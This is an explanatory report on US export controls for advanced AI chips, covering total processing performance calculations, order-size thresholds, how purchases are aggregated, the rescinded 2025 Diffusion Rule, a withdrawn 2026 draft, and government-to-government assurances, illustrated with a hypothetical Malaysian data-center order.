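# Reviewing large AI chip exports: order-size thresholds and government-to-government assurances

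## How the United States controls AI chip exports

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used in data centers to train and run large AI models. Sellers need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to export these chips to some destinations, and to some buyers wherever they are. Officials reviewing a sale first check who the buyer is, who owns it, and what it wants the chips for. For very large sales, they can also make the review stricter as the order gets bigger and ask the buyer's government for assurances about what happens to the chips. In January 2025, the US government put both practices into a single worldwide rule, but it never enforced that rule and has not replaced it with another general one.

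### Why BIS controls the chips

The present controls date from October 7, 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has widened them several times since. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-run aim as limiting the access of companies headquartered in China to the computing power they need for frontier AI models, military or civilian.

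BIS justifies the controls by what a capable AI model could do for a hostile government or group. In its rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), it cited US intelligence assessments that AI models could enable advanced military applications, support powerful cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It gave much the same reasons in a later rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), but wrote "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order had changed the official term. The "SI chips" in recent BIS documents are AI chips.

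Most of these concerns are about what could happen. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the January 2025 rule, the White House made the stronger claim that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American-made, for such purposes. Still, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has wanted to stop foreign sales in general. The same chips serve hospitals, banks and universities, and both administrations have wanted the world to build on American technology. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it repeated that it meant to promote the global use of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Reviewers therefore have to let most sales through and stop a few, even though the chips are identical.

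### Licences, exceptions and conditions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods need a licence, for which destinations, buyers and uses. The Commerce Control List sorts these goods into ten categories, according to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*. Advanced AI chips fall under electronics, with the code 3A090, and the servers that hold them fall under computers, with the code 4A090. The regulations also cover certain goods made outside the United States with American technology, which is important for AI chips because factories in Asia make most of them.

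The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS can change its rules immediately. For example, the July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which the Federal Register published as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on the day it first went on public display.

A *licence* is an approval for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, officials review the parties and the purpose, and the approval covers the activity "as specified on the application", in the wording of a University of Arkansas at Little Rock glossary. If the buyer or the purpose changes, the existing licence does not cover the change.

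A *licence exception* is a standing permission to export without an individual licence, provided the exporter meets stated conditions. BIS does not examine the shipment in advance. The exporter decides whether it qualifies, keeps the records, and is held responsible later if it was wrong. Two exceptions were already available for exports to the UAE before July 2026, although neither is specific to AI chips. One covers shipments of certain goods up to a set value. The other covers certain software and technology, and the exporter must first obtain a written assurance about where the products of that technology will go. BIS was therefore using a size limit and an assurance long before anyone thought of applying them to data centers, although the assurance came from the private recipient rather than a government.

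A *licence condition* is a term of approval that BIS sets and the licence holder must follow. It might limit who can use the goods or require the holder to report on them. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS allowed case-by-case approval of some chips for China, subject to conditions that included customer screening and a volume cap of 50 percent of US sales of the same product.

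The difference matters for large orders because the timing of the check depends on the instrument. With a licence, officials check before the chips leave. With an exception, they rely on the exporter's judgment, and with a condition, they rely on someone's conduct after delivery, possibly for years.

### One shipment and its vocabulary

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells one rack of 72 GB300-class chips, which Nvidia designs for large data centers, to a privately owned company in Malaysia. The company plans to use the rack to run a customer-service chatbot. A freight forwarder in Singapore transfers the rack from one ship to another.

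The server maker is the *exporter*, the party with the authority to decide on and control sending the goods out of the country. The Malaysian company is both the purchaser and the *ultimate consignee*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the principal party abroad that receives the goods. The forwarder is an intermediate consignee, an agent who takes possession of the rack to get it delivered. The *end user* is whoever abroad receives and ultimately uses the goods, which here is also the Malaysian company. If the company had bought the rack for a hospital to install and run, the hospital would be the end user, and officials would need to know about it. The *end use* is the chatbot.

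After the rack reaches Malaysia, selling it or changing its use can require a new authorization. Selling it to a buyer in Vietnam would be a *reexport*, a shipment from one foreign country to another. Selling it to another Malaysian firm, or keeping it but changing its use, would be a *transfer (in-country)* under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) revised the definitions of these terms together. *Diversion* is the movement of chips to a person, place or use that BIS did not authorize. The rack might be shipped from Singapore to China instead of Malaysia, or it might reach Malaysia, pass an inspection, and go to China a year later.

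These definitions depend on where the hardware goes, which left a gap. A Chinese company that rents the Malaysian rack over the internet never receives any hardware. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this treatment of cloud services to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that conclusion in 2014. No control specifically covered *remote access*, the use of chips over a network by a customer who never holds them, until November 2026.

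Whether the rack needs a licence depends largely on its destination. The EAR sort countries into *country groups*, which are lists labelled with a letter and number, and a country can be on several. Two groups recur with AI chips. Group A:5 holds close partners with the widest licence exceptions, and group D:5 holds arms-embargoed countries, including China. A company headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, needs a licence for advanced chips wherever they are delivered.

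Malaysia is in neither group. Until November 2026, BIS enforced its licence requirement only for certain D-group destinations and for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The Texas server maker could therefore have shipped to a Malaysian-owned buyer without a licence. It now needs one because BIS has added Malaysia to a short list of places where it sees a high risk of diversion.

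### Why quantity matters

Many controlled goods are dangerous even as single items, but one rack of AI chips can do little more than run a chatbot or help a university laboratory with its simulations. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of chips, joined by fast links so that they all work on one job.

In its January 2025 announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), BIS set a threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 computational operations in training. Assuming a round figure of 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, the rack of 72 performs 7.2 × 10^16 per second and would take about 44 years to reach the threshold. If the Malaysian company instead bought 500 racks, or 36,000 chips, for a single data center, and the chips worked together equally well, the same training run would take about 32 days.

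In January 2025, the White House wrote that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were for the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced chips or fewer, and that universities, medical institutions and research organizations placed many of these for "clearly innocuous purposes". The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, described the exception for such orders as covering amounts of computing power that do not present significant national security risks. If that is right, a size threshold greatly reduces the number of orders officials must review and adds little security risk.

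An order-size threshold only works if someone adds up related orders, because a determined buyer can split a large order into small ones or place them through several companies. A threshold may also miss orders from buyers who only want to run finished models, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and BIS's stated concern in the November 2026 rule covers both uses. Order size indicates how much damage a wrong decision could do, but it is only weak evidence about whether the buyer is honest, since cloud companies buy tens of thousands of chips as a normal part of their business.

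### What the two ideas add to a review of the buyer

Officials who review a buyer are judging one company at one moment. They can read its ownership records, look up its directors, and ask what the data center is for. They will sometimes be wrong, and larger orders warrant more scrutiny because mistakes about them can do more harm. Misjudging the buyer of one rack puts 72 chips in the wrong hands, while misjudging the buyer of 500 racks could hand over the means to train an advanced model in about a month. It therefore makes sense to spend more time on the larger order, demand more evidence, and attach conditions that would be unreasonable for a single rack.

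A government-to-government assurance is a commitment by the buyer's government to the exporting government about the security, location or use of the chips. It addresses the limits of what even an honest buyer can promise. The company may be sold, go bankrupt, or take on a customer it knows little about, and American investigators have no police powers in a country such as Malaysia. The Malaysian government has those powers, runs the customs service and the courts, can stop a shipment at the port under its own export controls, and can let American officials in to inspect. BIS relied on this kind of cooperation when it eased the rules for the UAE in July 2026, citing the country's own trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there in its Federal Register notice.

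A government also has more to lose than one contract. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and would consider subjecting them to import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in export status. BIS can't make a comparable threat against a shell company, because the owners can close the company.

The value of a government's assurance depends on which government gives it and whether anyone can check it. A government that owns part of the buyer, or wants to use the data center itself, has a stake in the project it is vouching for. Even with an assurance, the United States still needs to find out where the chips are, though the assurance may make it easier to get access to the data center.

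Both ideas can also strain diplomatic relations. When BIS dropped the January 2025 rule, it said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". It also objected to the burden on companies. Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters in March 2026 that people familiar with BIS's own draft replacement thought it seemed quite burdensome too.

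### The rules from January 2025 to December 2026

As of December 2026, no US rule in effect sorts AI chip orders worldwide into size bands with separate requirements for each. The November 2026 rule has a numerical threshold, but it measures the computing power that a data center supplies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, not the size of a purchase.

- **January 13, 2025:** BIS announces the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, with size limits and country caps, and sets May 15 as the main date for compliance.
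- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the January rule and promises a replacement.
- **March 13, 2026:** The Commerce Department withdraws a draft replacement, which it had sent for review in late February, without giving a reason.
- **July 10, 2026:** A BIS rule moves the UAE into group A:5 and lets its government and approved entities receive advanced chips without a licence.
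- **November 19, 2026:** A BIS rule on remote access takes effect, adds licence requirements for five countries, and formally rescinds the January 2025 rule.

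## Measuring the size of an order

The simplest measure of an order's size is the number of chips, but people count chips in different ways. The Malaysian company wants 500 racks of GB300-class hardware. NVIDIA's technical description lists 36 "superchips" in each rack. Each superchip joins one ordinary processor to two graphics processors (GPUs), and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon. A seller could truthfully describe the order as 18,000 chips (counting superchips), 36,000 (counting GPUs, the usual practice) or 72,000 (counting the pieces of silicon in the GPUs). BIS mostly avoids the problem by measuring computing power, which is the same however the seller counts the parts.

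### Total processing performance

The EAR measure a chip's computing power by its *total processing performance* (TPP). The definition is in Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip could in theory perform each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. Manufacturers count it as two operations, and the 2 in the formula follows that convention. Their data sheets already include the doubling, so anyone starting from a data sheet can use a shorter version:

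TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip can typically handle about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference, so a chip doesn't look twice as powerful when its maker quotes the 8-bit speed.

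The note also requires the exporter to use the highest TPP value if a chip has different values at different bit lengths. The exporter must use the speed for *dense* calculations, in which the chip processes every number. Many data sheets lead with a *sparse* speed, up to twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros arranged in a set pattern.

NVIDIA's H200, an older data center chip, has an advertised 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Its dense speed is half that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives 15,832. The 8-bit calculation gives the same result because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

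### The example order in TPP

GB300 systems use NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU. NVIDIA gives its dense speed as 15 petaflops at 4 bits and 5 petaflops at 8 bits, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At 16 bits, NVIDIA lists 360 petaflops with sparsity for the whole rack of 72 GPUs, or 2.5 petaflops dense per GPU.

| Bit length | Dense speed per GPU (trillions of operations per second) | TPP |
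|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The chip is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, which more than offsets the halved bit length, so 4 bits gives the highest TPP and the chip's official value is 60,000. The Malaysian order comes to 36,000 × 60,000, or 2.16 billion TPP. That equals about 136,400 H200s, or roughly 3.8 for each GB300-class chip.

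A reviewer who used the 16-bit speed, which works for the H200, would get 40,000 per chip and underestimate the order by a third. A reviewer could also overestimate the order by using the 8-bit figure of 720 petaflops from NVIDIA's page for the DGX GB300, its own version of the same rack. The page labels this figure "without sparsity", but it matches the sparse speed for 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's comparison of its chip generations, which lists dense and sparse speeds side by side. Treating it as a dense speed would give 80,000 per chip and 2.88 billion for the order.

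TPP is also only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* describes a standard training test that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, working at 4 bits, finished 1.9 times as fast as 512 ordinary Blackwell GPUs had at 8 bits. The Ultra's TPP is 1.5 times the ordinary Blackwell's 40,000, while its raw operation speed at 4 bits is 3 times the ordinary chip's at 8 bits. On this one test, the TPP ratio was too low but closer to the measured gain than the ratio of raw speeds, though better software may account for some of that gain.

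TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data more than 40 percent faster, which helps when running large models. BIS therefore set a separate limit on memory speed in its January 2026 policy on sales to China. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is under both limits, and a GB300-class chip, at 60,000 and about 8,000, is over both. These limits apply to each chip, however many the buyer wants. To measure an order, officials add up the TPP of all the chips in it.

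### Converting the thresholds into chips

Four totals matter for large orders. BIS's November 2026 rule sets a remote-access threshold of 12 million. The January 2025 rule sets the other three: 26.9 million for the small-order exception, 253 million for advance certification to BIS of certain large shipments, and 790 million for a country's allocation over several years. The table gives the largest whole number of chips, or of full 72-chip racks, that fits within each total.

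| Total TPP | H200s | GB300-class chips | Full GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 757 | 200 | 2 |
| 26.9 million | 1,699 | 448 | 6 |
| 253 million | 15,980 | 4,216 | 58 |
| 790 million | 49,898 | 13,166 | 182 |

Two hundred GB300-class chips total exactly 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying when access exceeds that figure, so on that description it would first apply at 201 chips.

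When people describe the January 2025 limits as "about 1,700 chips" or "about 50,000 chips", they mean chips like the H100 or H200. For GB300-class chips, those numbers are too high by a factor of nearly four. The Malaysian order is for 36,000 chips, which is fewer than 50,000, but it is about 2.7 times the 790 million limit and 80 times the 26.9 million limit.

### Counting chips or computing power

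Suppose that in January 2025 one government had capped a country's purchases at 50,000 chips, and another had capped them at 790 million TPP. For H200s, the two caps would have been almost identical. The Malaysian order of 500 racks would use 72 percent of the chip cap, but under the TPP cap the company could buy only 182 of those racks.

The gap grows further with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA gives Rubin's 4-bit speeds as 35 petaflops for training and 50 for running models. Depending on which figure BIS accepted as the dense peak, a Rubin chip would have a TPP of 140,000 or 200,000. A cap of 50,000 chips would allow 7 to 10 billion TPP, roughly 9 to 13 times what it allowed with H200s. Under the TPP cap, the number of chips allowed would fall to between 3,950 and 5,642.

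A limit on total processing performance (TPP) fits the security concern better than a limit on the number of chips. Better chips don't increase the computation needed to train a given AI model, so a fixed chip count becomes looser each year as chips improve. A chip count also encourages buyers to choose the most powerful chips, since every chip counts equally toward the cap.

A fixed TPP limit catches more ordinary buyers as chips become more powerful. A university could fit 1,600 H200s under the 26.9 million limit, but replacing them with 1,600 GB300-class chips would put it well over. The limit would allow fewer than 200 Rubin chips. To keep the exception covering the same kinds of buyer, officials have to raise the limit from time to time, and each time they must decide again how much computing power is harmless.

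Chip counts are much easier to check, though, because an inspector can count GPUs and read their serial numbers but can't see TPP. A practical solution is to set the limit in TPP and have the licence list the model and exact number of chips, so that officials can compare the paperwork with the hardware.

### Which purchases to add together

The total also depends on which purchases officials add together, a choice known as *aggregation*. This choice matters more than the exact threshold because a buyer can often split an order. Suppose that orders to Malaysia above 26.9 million TPP got a full review and smaller ones went through automatically. (In reality the company needs a licence for an order of any size, but splitting could still make each application look minor.) The largest delivery of full racks under the limit would be six racks, with 432 chips and 25.92 million TPP.

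If officials looked at each shipment separately, the company could split its 500 racks into 83 deliveries of six and one of two. All of them would arrive without a full review, and the company would not have had to lie. One of the January 2025 thresholds may have had this weakness. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the 253 million figure applied to the cumulative TPP of the items "intended for the shipment". Read literally, that wording would have let the company import its racks in nine deliveries without giving BIS the certification in advance.

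Adding up each buyer's purchases over a year is stricter, and BIS used that approach for the 26.9 million exception. The company's second six-rack delivery would take its total to 51.84 million and trigger a review. It could take one delivery in December and another in January, when the count restarts, but at one delivery a year it would need 84 years to receive all its racks. A quicker way would be to have the owner register 84 companies and give each of them one delivery. The results then depend on what officials add together:

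| What officials add together | Largest total they find | Above 26.9 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Each shipment | 25.92 million | No |
| Each buyer's purchases in a year | 25.92 million | No |
| All purchases by one corporate group | 2.16 billion | Yes |
| All chips at one data center | 2.16 billion | Yes |
| All purchases in one country | At least 2.16 billion | Yes |

Adding up by corporate group means treating every company under the same ultimate parent as one buyer. The EAR have used this method before, in a January 2025 provision for companies that BIS had approved in advance to run data centers in many countries. The provision, which still appears in an August 2026 copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile, limited how much of their computing power these companies could place outside a group of partner countries. Each company's total included chips owned by "all its subsidiary and parent entities",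 so it would also include any bought second-hand or before the limit began.

Adding up orders by corporate group does not work if the owner hides the connection between companies, for example by having friends hold the shares. It also fails when the buyers have no common owner. Eighty-four independent investors could each buy six racks and lease them to the same operator for use in one data center. Officials who added up the chips by data center would still count all 504 racks, regardless of who owned them.

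The operator could respond by spreading the chips across several buildings. BIS addressed this in the November 2026 rule by applying the 12 million threshold across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supplied 150 GB300-class chips' worth of computing power to a Chinese-headquartered customer would total 18 million TPP, although each would be below the threshold by itself. The firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing power serving such customers from the rest, and encourages the industry to comment on how the computing power is added up. Chips in unlinked buildings can't easily work on one training run, but they can still run separate copies of a finished model. Counting linked sites together is therefore better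 at catching attempts to train a large model than attempts to use one.

Country totals don't depend on finding the owner or the building, but they treat unrelated buyers as one. If Malaysia had an allocation of 790 million TPP, the example company could use all of it and leave nothing for an unrelated hospital. A company could also spread its purchase across borders. With 167 racks in Malaysia, 167 in Thailand and 166 in Indonesia, it would use at most about 721 million TPP in each country and stay under each country's cap of 790 million. To notice this, officials would need a worldwide total for the corporate group. The cap on China sales in BIS's January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, is also a country total, but it grows with the seller's American sales.

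Each of these methods misses something, so a threshold would work best if officials calculated at least two totals, one for the corporate group worldwide and one for the data center and any sites linked to it. To stay under the threshold, a buyer would then have to hide who owns the chips and also scatter them across unlinked sites, and scattering them would make them less useful for training.

### The records needed to add orders up

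Officials need the exact model and number of GPUs in every order, along with each model's dense processing speeds, to calculate total processing performance (TPP). They need this information from every seller, because a buyer could purchase six racks from one server maker and six more from a competitor, and neither seller would see the other's order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is better placed to notice because it receives licence applications from all exporters, but its records have gaps too. It gets no application when a sale needs no licence, and American customs filings don't cover servers that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. The November 2026 rule partly fills one gap. Sales to US-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries don't need the new licence, but BIS requires exporters to report them, which could help officials add these purchases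 to the rest.

Ownership records are harder to get right. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they already have reason to trace a buyer's owners, but mainly to find out whether the ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. To add up orders, officials need to know which other companies have the same parent. An exporter could correctly report that none of the 84 Malaysian companies had a Chinese owner without anyone realizing that they all belonged to the same person.

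The end user matters as well as the purchaser. If a distributor buys 80 racks for 80 hospitals, counting them all under the distributor's name makes many small orders look like one large one. If several distributors are buying for one data center, the same method hides a large order. Officials need to know each rack's installation address, its future operator, and any network links to other sites. They also need to know what chips the operator already has, including leased ones.

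Electricity is a useful check on the size of an order because a large data center needs a large power supply. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 1,400 watts for each Blackwell Ultra GPU. The 36,000 GPUs in the Malaysian order could therefore draw about 50 megawatts, before counting other processors or cooling, while the 432 in a six-rack order could draw about 0.6 megawatts. If a company applied for six racks but had arranged 60 megawatts of power for the building, officials would have good reason to ask what other equipment it planned to install and who was buying that equipment.

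## What each size of order triggers

Since January 2025, the US government has written three schedules for what the size of a chip order requires. The January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set yearly limits for buyers and quotas for countries. A draft that the Commerce Department sent to other agencies in February 2026 sorted orders by number of chips. A January 2026 policy on China limits a seller's exports to a share of its American sales. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and Commerce withdrew the February draft, so only the China policy has governed licence applications.

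| Schedule | Size | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Any amount, for companies based in 18 partner countries | No licence, but the buyer certifies how it will use the chips |
| | Up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | No licence, but the exporter notifies BIS |
| | Up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, or 1.58 billion if its government gives assurances | A licence, which BIS presumes it will grant |
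| | Above the country's quota | Refusal, unless BIS has validated the data center operator |
| Commerce draft, March 2026, as Reuters described it | Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possible exemption, if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer accepts software against clustering |
| | Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| | Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US officials as well |
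| | 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centers, or security guarantees |
| China policy, January 2026 | Up to half the computing power sold to US customers in the same chip | Case-by-case review |
| | More than half | A presumption that BIS will refuse |

### The 2025 quotas

Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concentrated on keeping even small numbers of chips away from countries such as China, because their armed forces could use them. With the Diffusion Rule, it turned to large numbers of chips in other countries. BIS had concluded that exporting enough chips to train advanced models carried some risk of theft or diversion in any country, and it pointed to Chinese companies that had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any buyer in any country, then exempted or favored sales BIS considered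 low-risk.

Buyers in 18 partner countries and territories had the easiest route. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries. The White House described sales to them as free of restrictions, which was nearly true. The buyer and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in one of these places, and the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough computing power to train a controlled model. A Malaysian company building a data center in Germany would not have qualified. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it would have needed a licence, although BIS planned to presume approval for exports to the partner countries.

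The list left out many friendly governments. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the middle group included members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore. The firm thought the common factor was that Washington did not believe these governments had adopted comparable controls on AI chips.

In that middle group, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence. The limit covered the buyer's total from all exporters. The buyer certified to the exporter that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy. The exporter also had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor. These terms made it harder to hide who was getting the chips, though BIS still relied on the buyer to add up its own purchases.

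BIS wanted this exemption to stay "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", and it does. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, the 448 GB300-class chips that fit under the limit would take about seven years to perform 10^26 operations.

Larger orders needed a licence and counted against the country's quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota. After that, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it would apply a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn called it a presumption of denial, which would have left an applicant some room to argue. A government could double its country's quota to 1.58 billion TPP by giving the United States assurances. The White House said the government would have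 to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

Every country in the group had the same quota, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *The Parting Blow*. India could therefore import no more under its quota than Malta. A uniform quota spared BIS from judging each country's needs, but it did not reflect the size of the economy or the risk of diversion. Small orders did not count toward the quota, so a Malaysian hospital could still have bought 400 GB300-class chips after larger buyers had used up the country's quota.

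The quota may also have been large enough for a buyer to train the most advanced models, although BIS intended it to support any model "short of the frontier". The 790 million TPP covers about 13,000 GB300-class chips. If one company put them all in a single cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 88 days, on the same assumption as before. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time. BIS expected leading developers to build much bigger clusters within a few years, so the same quota might have kept buyers behind the frontier later.

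### Larger allowances for validated operators

A data center operator could exceed the quotas by becoming a *validated end user*, a company that BIS approves in advance after reviewing its ownership, security and customers. The requirements included FedRAMP High, the strictest security level in the US government's program for approving cloud services. BIS offered two versions of validated end user status.

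A *national* validated end user could have its headquarters anywhere except Macau or an arms-embargoed country, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. The White House put the limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times an ordinary country's quota. BIS released this allowance through quarterly caps. Gibson Dunn reported that BIS had set the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require.

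A *universal* validated end user had to come from the United States or a partner country. It could buy any amount, but BIS limited where the chips could go:

- At least 75 percent of the company's AI computing power had to stay in the United States and partner countries.
- No more than 7 percent could go to any one country outside that group.
- A company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its computing power at home.

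Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for such location requirements, which limited how much a company could build abroad based on how much it built elsewhere. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Malaysia only if it was also expanding in places BIS trusted more.

Chips for validated companies did not use up the host country's quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose licensed purchases counted against the quota until it gained national status and received its own allowance. The separate allowance gave large buyers a reason to accept stricter security, an incentive BIS listed among the purposes of the quotas.

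The example order shows how strong the incentive could be. Its 500 racks total 2.16 billion TPP, and even Malaysia's doubled quota would have covered only 365 of them. The company's best option would have been to apply for national status. Its order equals about 136,400 H200s, or 43 percent of the two-year allowance under that status, though the quarterly caps might have forced delivery in stages. It could instead have rented the same computing power from an American cloud company with universal status. That company would have needed about 514,000 GB300-class chips worldwide before it could put 36,000 of them in Malaysia.

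### How the government dropped the rule

None of this came into operation. BIS abandoned the schedule 48 hours before companies had to begin complying, according to Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company. BIS's press release of May 13, 2025, promised a formal rescission, but eight months later the rule was still in the EAR (Baker McKenzie, 2026), even though BIS had told its staff to ignore it.

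The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was asked whether Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it through special procedures. Commerce argued that it had issued the press release only as a first step toward a rescission and to tell the public how it meant to use its discretion.

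GAO accepted half of that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12. It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter, and had in practice suspended the rule's licensing and reporting requirements. GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. GAO addressed only this procedural question, and the quotas remained unenforced.

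BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the quotas and the small-order exemption, on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception for chips that companies are still developing, making or storing, and the worldwide reach of American controls over chips made abroad.

BIS never turned down a buyer because a country had reached its quota, so there is no record of how the quotas would have worked. The regulations also had a list for governments whose assurances had earned them a higher quota. In CustomsMobile's July 2025 copy, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the list has a heading but no names.

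### The March 2026 draft

The Commerce Department's planned replacement sorted orders into bands by number of chips. Alper and Nellis described the bands in Reuters on March 5, 2026, based on a document they had seen.

Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. It would have been exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from joining others in a cluster. The software requirement addressed order-splitting, because if the software worked, a buyer who collected dozens of exempt batches could not combine them to train a large model.

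Companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. The Trump administration had already required these from Saudi Arabia. US export control officials could also have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips. For 200,000 chips or more, the administration was considering whether to require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centers or provide security guarantees.

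Bloomberg also reported on the draft, with important differences. *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Bloomberg's account, says shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified review, with some exemptions. Buyers of larger amounts would have needed preclearance from Commerce before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business activities and accept inspections. Governments would have become involved only when one company operated 200,000 GB300 chips in one country. They would then have had to offer both security assurances and investment, whereas Reuters described these as alternatives.

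The two accounts imply different requirements for the Malaysian company. On the Reuters account, its 36,000 chips fall in the band up to 100,000, so Malaysia's government would have had to give assurances. On Bloomberg's, the company would have needed preclearance and a licence but no assurances from its government.

An order's band also depends on the unit used to count chips. Bloomberg's bands refer to GB300 chips, while Reuters wrote only of "chips". If the draft had converted orders into H200 equivalents, the company's order would have counted as about 136,400 chips, which would have moved it into the next band Reuters described and exposed it to visits by American officials.

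If the bands did mean GB300-class chips, their thresholds were much higher than the Diffusion Rule's limits. The smallest band would have ended at 60 million TPP, more than twice that rule's yearly exemption. The largest would have begun at 12 billion TPP, about 15 times a country's original quota. Neither account mentions a ceiling, so a buyer who met the conditions could apparently have obtained any amount Washington was willing to approve.

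According to Freifeld, the draft appeared on a government website on February 26 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", and Commerce withdrew it on March 13. A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine global AI dominance with national security. An administration official gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), saying that the text was a draft and any discussions of it were preliminary.

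The former official's account fits the other evidence better. A source told Axios, in *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, that the draft was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and had left Commerce, a step that requires the secretary's signature. A White House official said in the same article that the draft did not reflect the president's position on export controls.

### The cap on sales to China

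Under the January 2026 China policy, BIS compares a seller's exports of a chip with its American sales of the same chip. The Diffusion Rule and the March draft instead used the absolute size of an order or of a country's total.

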